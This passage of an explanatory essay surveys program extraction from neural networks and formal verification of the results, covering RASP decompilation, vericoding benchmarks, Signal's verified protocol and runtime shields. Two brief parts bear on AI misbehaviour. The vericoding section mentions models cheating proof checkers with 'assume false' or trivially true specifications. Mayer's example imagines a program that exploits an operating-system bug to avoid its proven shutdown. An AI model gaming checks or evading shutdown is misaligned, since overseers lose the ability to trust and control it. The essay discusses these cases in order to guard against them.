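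### Where decompilation failed

All the networks were trained on inputs of at most 50 tokens, and the researchers counted a network as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. At least one network generalized on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method succeeded on all eight. The second group of tasks was 17 simple formal languages, for which the network had to list the symbols that could come next. Networks generalized on 14 of these, and the method succeeded on nine. In this main set of experiments, the method failed on every network that did not generalize.

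Some of the nine successes are very easy. Three of the programs use no attention. For strings made up only of 1s, the program is a single line that always gives the same answer.

The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalized were copying with unrestricted repeats, parity and binary addition. The best transformer for addition solved only 50% of problems even at the lengths it was trained on, whereas MIPS had recovered the schoolbook method from an RNN with two hidden numbers. The programs available to extract therefore depend on the kind of network as well as the task.

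Huang and colleagues view the failures as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers" rather than a defect in their method. According to an earlier conjecture, transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. If so, the networks that generalize have probably learned such a program, while the others rely on tangled heuristics and have no short program to extract. Two further tests support this explanation. Even with layer normalization left in place, most of the failed networks needed dense connections to reproduce their own behavior. The researchers also took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did badly on longer inputs, and required the extracted program to match them only at the training lengths. Three could then be decompiled, but the other three still could not, despite their high accuracy at those lengths.

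The explanation does not cover the five formal languages on which the method failed even though the networks generalized perfectly. In each case, a constant could not replace layer normalization. One of the five failures is expected in theory, because a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express that language. But the method also failed on brackets nested up to three deep, after succeeding with limits of two, four and twelve, and it seems unlikely that a short program exists for those limits but not for three. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a program that exists.

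A network also doesn't have to generalize well to be decompiled. When the researchers retrained networks from ten random starts per task, they could decompile at least three that fell short of the 90% mark for generalization.

As with MIPS, the results depend on the choice of network. For each task, the researchers tried all 108 combinations of five training settings and kept the network that generalized best. On the counting task, only one of the ten retrained networks generalized.

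Other researchers have tested extraction on transformers known to contain a program. A tool called Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, and Huang and colleagues cite three attempts to recover the programs from the weights. Researchers can then compare the recovered program with the original. But these networks are built to mirror a program, so success with them is weak evidence about networks that learned from data.

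Ordinary networks have no original program to compare the extracted one with, and matching outputs do not show which algorithm the network uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. The transformers built from these programs were all over 96% accurate. This ambiguity does little harm if the extracted program will replace the network, since a proof about a sorting program holds even if the network used another algorithm. It matters more to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the network from the program.

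### Python in place of attention patterns

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is too varied and includes grammar and world knowledge as well as algorithms. They think language models more plausibly contain short programs for particular tasks, and point to induction heads as a sign of this. They leave testing this to future work.

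Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did study language models, but with the much narrower goal of predicting each head's attention weights. For every head in four models, they recorded the weights on simple short stories and gave a summary of the strongest ones to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function that takes only the text and returns a full table of attention weights. After seeing the examples on which its function did best and worst, the model could revise it once. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

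To score a program, the researchers take the smaller of the predicted and real weights at each position in the table and add these up. They do the same with the larger weights, then divide the first sum by the second to get the overlap. If a head gives three earlier words the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the smaller numbers add up to 0.7 and the larger to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%. Because real and predicted weights both add up to 1, an overlap of 69% means that about 82% of the predicted weight matches the real weight.

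Using the best program in the library for each head gave an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B. The paper's appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). Programs did worse on the fourth model, BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words.

The best program for a head was almost always one written for a different head. This was true in 99.9% of cases in TinyLlama, where a head's own program had an average overlap of only 28%. Many heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, and one simple program can describe a large number of them. Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles, but larger models may simply have more heads with an easy pattern.

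A high overlap doesn't prove that a program can replace the head, so the researchers ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured the effect on *perplexity*, a measure of a language model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity rose by 16% in the best case, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 11.6. These were the easiest heads to imitate, and the test used the same kind of stories as the programs' examples.

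Two comparisons help to interpret this figure. In the first, the researchers gave each head a program for a different type of attention pattern from its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced 10% of the heads, so the right programs clearly capture something about what the heads do. In the second, they deleted the same heads. For GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads was worse than replacing them with the right programs, however many heads were involved. For TinyLlama, the results did not differ until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads to be replaced contribute so little that a model can nearly do without them.

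This weakens their claim that programs can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of all heads. Their evidence is that the models did about as well on six sets of multiple-choice questions with that many heads replaced. But on the same questions, deleting heads from GPT-2 hurt its scores only slightly more than replacing them did, until about half were gone. If a model answers just as well without a head, we can't tell from its answers whether a program has captured what the head does. Each score also comes from only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, which could hide a modest loss.

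Even a perfect set of programs would leave most of the network in place. An attention pattern determines how much each position contributes to the average, but learned weights still determine what information each position contributes. The MLPs, which transform that information, are also unchanged. A verifier would therefore have to deal with both a neural network and the Python inside it. Some of the Python may not be purely symbolic, since the programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library that uses trained models to analyze grammar.

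### What the two studies show about scale

Huang and colleagues extract complete programs, but only from networks with at most four layers and four heads per layer, each trained on one task whose rule was known in advance. Hayes and colleagues work with a model that has 672 heads, but they convert only one part of each head, and only approximately. Neither study produced a complete program for anything a language model can do.

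Whether a network learned a short rule seems to matter more than how many layers it has. The four-layer network for the most frequent letter reduced to the same three lines as the one-layer network, although its exact program was almost 300,000 times as long. A language model has learned a great many things, and some of them, such as facts, have no short rule. Tegmark's suggestion of moving the facts into a database would help, but someone would first have to separate them from the algorithms, and neither study attempts this.

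For some skills, it might be enough to extract the program from a small model instead of a large one. Sun and Toneva propose a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm, which compares their internal activations and works even if the algorithm is unknown. On the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", language models from the same family scored high for similarity even when their sizes were very different. The test rated the 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia as equivalent, in line with earlier research that had examined both by hand.

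A program for one skill would still cover only a small part of what a language model does. Developers could run the program instead of the model whenever that skill is needed, as long as they had a reliable way to detect when it is. They would need the network for everything else, or another way to turn its knowledge into code.

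## Having a model write the verified program itself

Developers can ask a model to write the program instead of decoding the model's weights. But the program may have little to do with what the model computes when it does the task itself.

### From a specification to a proof

Vericoding starts with a specification, usually written by a person. Suppose someone wants a program that finds the largest number in a list. The answer m has to occur in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. In Dafny, the specification, program and proof can look like this:

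```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The person supplies the first four lines, which require a list with at least one number and state the two conditions on m. The model writes everything between the outer braces. Its program reads the list from left to right and keeps the largest number so far. The invariants tell Dafny what to prove about the loop:

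- Before the loop, m is the first number, so it occurs in the list and is at least as large as the only number read.
- Each pass replaces m if the next number is larger, so m is still in the list and at least as large as every number read.
- When the loop stops, k equals the length of the list, so m is at least as large as every number in it.

Suppose the model's first attempt had started m at 0 and then read the whole list. That program gives the right answer whenever the list contains a non-negative number, so many tests would miss the mistake. For the list −5, −3 it returns 0, which is not in the list. Dafny would report that it cannot prove "m in a" at the start of the loop, and the model could use that message to fix the program.

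Bursuc and colleagues automated this cycle. Their system gives a model a file with gaps for the program and the proof, inserts the model's answer and runs the proof checker. If the check fails, the system returns the error messages to the model, which usually has five attempts in total. A separate script checks for cheating. In some languages, for instance, a model can write "assume false", which lets the checker prove anything, because everything follows from a contradiction. The system also stops models from replacing the specification with one that is always true.

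### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. Bursuc and colleagues took existing verification problems, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical software, and removed any programs and proofs. They used language models to translate many of the specifications between three languages, then tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language.

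| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The commonly quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% therefore combine the successes of all nine models, and no single model came close to them. A developer could still achieve the combined rates by running every model and keeping any answer the proof checker accepts.

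Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, while in Lean the model has to choose the steps itself. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's low success rate probably also reflects training, since models had seen Lean mainly in mathematics. In all three languages, the models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Adding an English description of the task did not help significantly.

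Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. A group of 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which includes the specification for binary addition, was especially hard. Even with ten attempts per model, the nine models together solved 48% of these in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. A program could also pass without doing what was intended, because about a quarter of the solved tasks the researchers inspected had specifications that were too weak or badly translated.

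The rise from 68% to 96% was on an easier task, in which the model receives a finished Dafny program and adds only the hints the prover needs, such as invariants. Claude 3 Opus set a record of 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89% on the same 782 programs in 2025. The 96% is again the combined rate of several models, so the fair comparison is between 68% and 89%. By that comparison, the failure rate still fell by about two thirds in little more than a year.

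### Larger programs in 2026

By 2026, models were producing proofs far longer than those in the benchmark. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build whole verified software projects. One project, a program that summarizes a growing list of entries in a single short code, has 79 specifications. GPT-5.5 met all of them with 6,052 lines of proof. More than half of the proof text was in 99 helper theorems that the model devised itself, which made most of the required proofs short. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected that dividing proofs into subgoals like this would make long proofs feasible.

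The Lean project (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a C compression library, into Lean on its own. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI proved that decompressing any compressed data returns the original, up to a chosen size limit. The tests still matter because a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Another project, which verified a safety check in the programming language Move, took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Claude did much of the routine work on the project's 39,000 lines, but people still had to devise the new proof strategies.

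CompCert, a verified C compiler, originally took six years to build. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished design to follow, so the two times are not directly comparable.

Large projects also need rules about what an agent may change. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a procedure that first turns the published standard into a formal specification. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and agents write a theorem for every function but leave the proofs blank. After a review of the main theorems, the agents fill in the proofs, many of them in parallel. During this stage they cannot edit the specification, the axioms or the program without a person's approval.

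In all of these projects, people had already written the algorithm or the program. The results are strong evidence that AI can take over much of the work of translation and proof, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can express in code something that only it has learned.

### How far the Signal project has got

In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said his group was verifying Signal, which "will be the first ever formally verified messaging app". The public project, Signal Shot, began on 20 April 2026. It is a joint effort of Signal, the organization that develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark works on the project. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes the aim as verifying both the Signal protocol, which encrypts the messages, and the app.

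Tegmark (2026) set out the stages at the launch in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. One strand of work proves that the abstract protocol is secure against a defined attacker, while a parallel strand proves that individual functions in the Rust code compute what they should. The next stage connects the two, and later stages cover how the app manages its sessions and how the parts of the protocol work together. Humans write the specifications, and coding agents can write the proofs.

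A typical function does arithmetic on numbers so large that the program stores each one in five pieces. Its code is optimized for speed and is hard to check by reading. The theorem states that the output differs from the input by a multiple of a fixed prime number, and that each piece stays within its permitted size. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* tracks 607 functions in the library that contains this kind of arithmetic.

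The largest advance came from a separate team, Google DeepMind, which on 10 November 2026 presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had spent four weeks verifying the core of Signal's encryption. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and models wrote the specifications together, human experts reviewed every one, and agents then wrote the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents used about 1.2 million lines of Lean to reason about the protocol and 5.3 million to show that the compiled program implements the protocol. The agents flagged 1% of the material for people to check.

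The proof covers how two people establish a shared secret and how their keys change during a conversation. Frequent key changes limit the damage if an attacker obtains a key. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved the result insecure.

The proof covers only part of the messaging app. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that it applies to Signal's protocol library compiled for one kind of processor and operating system. It relies on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, and it assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) reports two practical attacks through features in the rest of the app that earlier formal analyses had missed. DeepMind also built on earlier proofs about smaller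 parts of the code, and Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) notes that Google would not disclose the cost.

Signal is a test of formal verification at scale, and the result is impressive. But its programmers wrote the software without using anything a neural network had learned. For re-implementation, the project supports the claim that AI can prove things about large programs once it has a program and a specification.

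### Writing a program is not the same as exporting a skill

A language model may be able both to add numbers and to write a program that adds them, but the two abilities may be unrelated. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) documented such a gap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the schoolbook method found in its training texts.

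If such a model writes an adding program, it will probably use the schoolbook method too. The program is more reliable than the model's own arithmetic, and a proof about it is as valid as it would be if the method had come from the weights. None of the code is extracted from the network, which is fine for a task like addition but a problem for a skill that no textbook explains, because the network is then the only source for the algorithm.

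Games show the same difference. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn a game's rules and some recorded play into a Python program that simulates the game. A standard search method then used the simulator to try out moves and choose one. The resulting players did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, including games invented for the study. Code written by a language model can therefore replace a language model without playing worse. But the model mainly coded the rules, which it had received in words. The strength of play came largely from the search, and what the model itself had learned about choosing good moves stayed in its weights.

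### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

In some cases a learned system has produced an explicit algorithm that nobody knew before. The clearest are in matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry of the product of two matrices is a sum of products of their entries. For two 2-by-2 matrices A and B, the top right entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The schoolbook method uses two multiplications for each of the four entries, eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and reusing the results. Two of his seven products are

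p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

and the top right entry is p + q. To check this, we multiply out:

p + q = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The unwanted terms cancel, so the formula is right for all numbers. A computer can check any scheme of this kind in the same way. For each entry of the result, it counts how often each product of an entry of A and an entry of B occurs, and compares that count with the definition. For 4-by-4 matrices, the result has 16 entries with 256 products to check for each, so the proof consists of 4,096 comparisons.

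Strassen's method also works when the entries are matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treats the search for better matrix multiplication schemes as a game. The board holds the 4,096 numbers that define the multiplication. Each move subtracts the contribution of one product, and the player tries to reach a board of zeros in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned by practice which moves to try, and the list of moves in a finished game is the new algorithm. AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It improved a program that searches for matrix multiplication schemes.

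| Matrices | Schoolbook | Best known before | New scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | 64 | 49 | 47 (AlphaTensor) |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 100 | 80 | 76 (AlphaTensor) |
| 4×4 by 4×4, with complex numbers | 64 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve) |

The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when the scheme is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of the 48-multiplication scheme need about 10% fewer multiplications than five levels of the 49-multiplication scheme.

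AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication schemes are good examples of using a neural network to find a program that runs without one. Each scheme is certain to be correct, so nobody needs to trust the system that found it. But the ability to search for schemes remains in the network, and anyone who wanted a better scheme for another size of matrix would have to run it again. The task also suits this approach unusually well, because it already had a perfect specification and a computer can score every candidate.

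### Tegmark's conjecture

To replace networks altogether, a system would have to put into code most of what it knows how to do, not just write good solutions to well-specified problems. Tegmark conjectures that the share a system can put into code grows with its intelligence, and he expects systems near superintelligence to be very good at analyzing what they know. He compares this to an expert who has found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. We would ask the expert for the method as code and verify that, rather than put the expert in the rocket to steer it.

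The first part of this has some support. More capable models write better programs and proofs. A model also has advantages over a human expert trying to explain a skill, because developers can give the model access to its own weights, run it on millions of examples and let it compare each draft of the program with its own behavior.

The conjecture, though, is about the fraction of a system's skills that it can write as code, and that fraction can fall even as the number of such skills rises. Suppose a system has 100 skills and can write 20 of them as code, and its successor has 1,000 and can write 150. The share has fallen from 20% to 15%. Developers who could deploy only the skills written as code would be giving up more than before, and would have a stronger reason to deploy the network instead.

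The other difficulty is timing. The 2025 conjecture doesn't remove Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier worry that exporting *all* of a network's knowledge may require human-level AI and so come too late. If the exportable share becomes large only near superintelligence, developers would have to build and run a very powerful network before its safe replacement exists, and keep it contained while it writes the code. Partial exports could arrive sooner, and progress in vericoding suggests they will, but they would help only with the skills they cover.

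People can write down how to do some tasks, such as adding, navigating or calculating a tax bill, but not others. Almost everyone can recognize a friend's face, yet nobody can state rules that would let a computer do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves note that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything humans know how to code, despite decades of attempts by many clever people.

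There are two possible explanations for such failures, with opposite consequences for the conjecture. People may lack access to what their brains compute, in which case a more intelligent system with access to its own weights could succeed. Or the skill may have no compact description, because it consists of a vast number of small regularities that only work together. A more intelligent system could then still write a program, but the program would be roughly as large and as hard to verify as the network. Each explanation is probably true of some skills, but it is not known how many of the skills that make language models useful fall under each.

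Researchers could test this conjecture directly by training models of increasing ability on skills for which no program has been published, such as judging positions in a newly invented game. Each model would do the task itself, then write a program that does it without calling any neural network. If guessing scores 50%, the model 90% and its program 80%, the program has recovered 30 of the model's 40 points above guessing, or 75%. If the conjecture holds, this percentage should rise with each generation of models on the same set of skills, including those that people find hard to explain.

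The experiment would also need a control, because a model that programs well might solve the task without having learned the skill. The control would be the same model before it trained on the game, writing a program from the same rules and examples. If its program does just as well, the trained model has put nothing it learned in training into its own program. Neither the vericoding benchmark nor the game study includes this comparison.

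## What a proof about the copy establishes

When a proof checker accepts a proof about a re-implementation, it confirms that the copy meets its specification. It doesn't confirm that the copy behaves like the source network, or that the specification captures what people want. The third premise requires the proof to be about what matters, and that depends partly on whether people run the copy or the source network.

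A controller for a 100-litre water tank reads the level each minute in whole litres and adds either 10 litres or nothing, while people may draw any amount. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Suppose the source network adds water at every level up to 90, and the extracted copy only up to 80. The copy never lets the tank overflow, because a level of 80 or less ends the minute at 90 or less, and a level above 80 can't rise since the copy adds nothing.

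The two controllers disagree at ten levels, 81 to 90, so the copy's fidelity is 90% when tested on every level from 1 to 100. The copy performs worse because it keeps less water in reserve and can run out sooner when demand is high. The proof still holds because it doesn't refer to the network.

Now suppose another network follows the copy's rule at every level except 95, where it adds water. The copy's fidelity to this network is 99%, and the proof about the copy still holds. But if the network controls the tank, it will add water when a full tank drains to 95 litres, and the tank will overflow if nobody draws water in the next minute. The proof does not cover the 1% of inputs on which the network and the copy differ, and all the dangerous inputs may be among them.

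More testing narrows this gap without closing it. If 3,000 random tests show no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the two systems disagree on fewer than one input in 1,000, as long as later inputs come from the same source. That bound does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker who is looking for an overflow, because they are not random.

A proof about the copy would also apply to the network if the two gave the same output on every possible input. An approximate match can be enough if the bound on the difference covers every input. For example, if the steering angles from a network and its copy never differ by more than 1 degree, and the copy's angle provably never exceeds 29 degrees, then the network's angle never exceeds 30. Showing that the difference is 1 degree on average, or at most 1 degree on the test inputs, does not prove this.

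### Running the copy alone

If the copy replaces the network, the extraction procedure needs no guarantee of its own. It can even treat the network as a source of hints. Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*, trained a small network to recognize which pairs of whole numbers (x, y) satisfy a hidden rule. In four of its eight hidden units, the two weights and the constant were in a ratio of roughly 2 : 3 : 9, and in the other four the ratio was roughly 4 : 1 : 0. This suggested that the expressions 2x + 3y + 9 and 4x + y mattered. A conventional algorithm, which made no use of the network, then combined them into a formula that fits the examples:

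4x + y > 0 and 2x + 3y + 9 < 0.

One intended use is to find loop invariants. A bad hint there only wastes time, because the verifier checks each proposed invariant.

### Letting a verified program overrule the network

Developers who want to keep the network's performance can leave it running and use the copy as a guard, usually called a *shield*. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built shields because a safety proof about an extracted program does not automatically apply to the network.

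Their main example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. With η for the angle and ω for the speed at which it changes, one extracted program sets the motor's action to

−12.05η − 5.87ω,

so it pushes against both the tilt and the movement. A random search found the two coefficients by imitating the network, with a large penalty for unsafe states. To prove the program safe, a solver looks for a *barrier*, a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

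- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- No step that the program takes increases E.

E never rises, so the states in which E is zero or negative form an invariant. The system starts in one of these states, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

Often no simple program has a barrier that covers all the starting states. The method then picks one starting state and halves the region around it until it finds a program and a barrier that work there. It repeats this with another starting state that no barrier covers yet. The result is a program with several branches, each with its own proven region. Nothing guarantees that this procedure ends, but it did on all 15 control systems in the study. For a pendulum that may tilt by no more than 23 degrees, it produced three branches.

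While the network runs, the guard calculates the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state lies in the proven region, the action goes ahead. If not, the guard substitutes the program's action, which keeps the system in that region. Zhu and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, a total of five million decisions per system. These are four of the results.

| System | Failures of the network alone | Failures with the guard | Times the guard intervened |
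|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 0 | 65 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 0 | 1,799 |
| Eight cars driving in a line | 40 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with 18 variables | 371 | 0 | 93,703 |

On seven of the other systems, the network never failed and the guard never intervened. The guard intervened so often on the eight cars because the network produced unsafe actions for several steps in a row. On the oscillator, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. The guard added less than 10% to the running time on every system except the oscillator, where it added 21%. On all 15 systems, the guarded network reached a steady state faster than the program alone, which is the reason for keeping the network.

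A guard can also make a network follow new rules without retraining. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the pendulum's permitted tilt from 90 to 30 degrees, the old network broke the new limit 41 times in 1,000 runs. A new guard prevented all 41 violations with 414 interventions. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) reports that a method called REVEL uses interventions as training data to improve the network through imitation.

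This arrangement gives a guarantee about a system with a neural network in it, and the copy's fidelity to the network affects only how often the guard steps in. But the guard relies on its prediction of the next state. Zhu and colleagues describe each system by equations, approximate these in steps of 0.01 seconds, and allow for disturbances up to a fixed bound. They assume engineers can estimate the bound by fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a rare gust of wind could exceed the bound and push the system out of the proven region.

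### Carrying a guarantee back to the network

Without a guard, a proof about the copy helps only if something bounds the difference between the copy and the network. Farooq and Iqbal's probability bound for their drones was above 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Andric (2025) tries to bound the difference for language models in *BlockCert*. The method builds a stand-in for each of a transformer's layers, or blocks, measures how closely each stand-in matches its layer, and applies a theorem to bound the difference across the whole stack.

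The theorem uses two numbers per block. The error ε is the largest possible distance between the outputs of the block and its stand-in on the same input. The stretch factor L, known as a Lipschitz constant, is the most by which either of them can magnify a difference between two inputs. Later blocks magnify the errors of earlier ones, so for three blocks the final outputs differ by at most

ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃.

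If every error is 0.01 and every stretch factor is 2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. Andric proved the general version in Lean, for any number of blocks.

This theorem is all that BlockCert proves. It applies only if each ε holds for every possible input, but Andric measured the errors on only a few prompts. For TinyLlama, which has 22 blocks, the larger test set had ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Each block receives a "certificate", a file that records the measured errors and digital fingerprints (hashes) of the weights and data. A checking tool confirms that repeating the calculation gives the same numbers. Andric describes the certificates as "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and contrasts them with formal proofs.

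Even with valid error bounds, the theorem would provide almost no useful information about TinyLlama. Andric's estimated upper limits on the stretch factors of five blocks ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000, and part of each estimate holds only for a small region of inputs. If the other blocks are similar, the theorem allows an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow beyond 10¹⁰⁰ by the last. The largest difference Andric observed was 2.13. In another test, Andric deliberately altered the sixteenth block, and a change of 4.26 there grew to about 42 at the end of the stack. This was roughly tenfold growth, whereas stretch factors of the estimated size would permit growth by a factor of 10³¹.

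The stand-ins are also no simpler than the blocks. Andric copied the weights unchanged in all the experiments, so the stand-ins differ from the blocks only in how the software carries out the same arithmetic. As expected, a TinyLlama made entirely of stand-ins had the same perplexity as the original to within 0.0001. Like a network transcribed into Python one multiplication at a time, it is no easier to verify than the original. BlockCert is useful for keeping an exact record of what someone extracted and tested. The theorem would apply equally to simpler stand-ins if someone could prove that their errors were small.

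### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Interpretability findings can also be used to prove something about the network directly, without a copy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and its task was to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the goal was to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each.

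Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy. This takes some 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of operations grows more than 64-fold with each number added to the input. To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied the weights. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and it copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number in the input dominates the output.

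Using only part of this knowledge removes most of the work of the proof. Gross and colleagues used the fact that the head outputs a weighted average to prove that a network of this design is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones. These contain only the input's largest number, its last number and at most one of the others. For the input [5, 9, 2, 7], they include [5, 9, 5, 7] and [2, 9, 2, 7]. A still shorter proof uses the whole explanation, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

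| What the proof checks | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Fewer cases, using the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The proven figure falls because it must hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out harms the network's accuracy as much as possible. Proofs of the same length gave better bounds when the explanation fitted a network's weights more closely.

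These proof strategies are valid for any weights, so a bound based on a mistaken explanation is still true, though weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations of networks, since a good explanation should yield a bound that is tight and takes little computation to prove.

The main obstacle is the same as in BlockCert. Gross and colleagues tried separately simplifying three of the matrices that determine where the head attends. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than their real effect, and the proven accuracy became trivial. In a trained network such errors mostly don't accumulate, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical behavior instead of the worst case, which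 would give up the certainty that motivates the proposal. An accuracy bound is also a limited safety guarantee, because a network with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly one input in twenty, and the proof doesn't identify those inputs.

Proofs about a copy that runs without the network avoid all these difficulties, because they don't have to account for differences between the two. They still depend on a description of the copy's surroundings.

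### Proofs about a model of the world

The proof about the water tank assumes that the gauge is accurate, that the valve adds exactly 10 litres and that no rain gets in. In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, Johannes Mayer imagines a program that has been proved to always shut itself down within a day. It exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof was correct for the program as written, but the verification tool did not model the operating system. Mayer argues that anything the tool does not model in detail is an opportunity for things to go wrong.

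Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues more broadly that formal verification deduces results from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Supporters of verification concede much of this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that even perfect laws of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. It also reports that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

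Its main reply is that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world. People who rely on testing assume that future inputs will resemble the tests, but they usually don't write this down. A proof requires an explicit *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, which other people can inspect and criticize. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing alone, though the explicit assumptions can still be false.

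The framework also allows the world model to be uncertain. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. If a controller provably stays safe for n steps within the model, it stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the tank, take ε = 0.0001 per minute. The guarantee is then about 87% for a day and 36% for a week. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be below about one in 50 million per minute. The formula is sound, but the value of ε has to come from experience with gauges, valves and weather rather than from a proof, and such small probabilities are hard to establish by observation.

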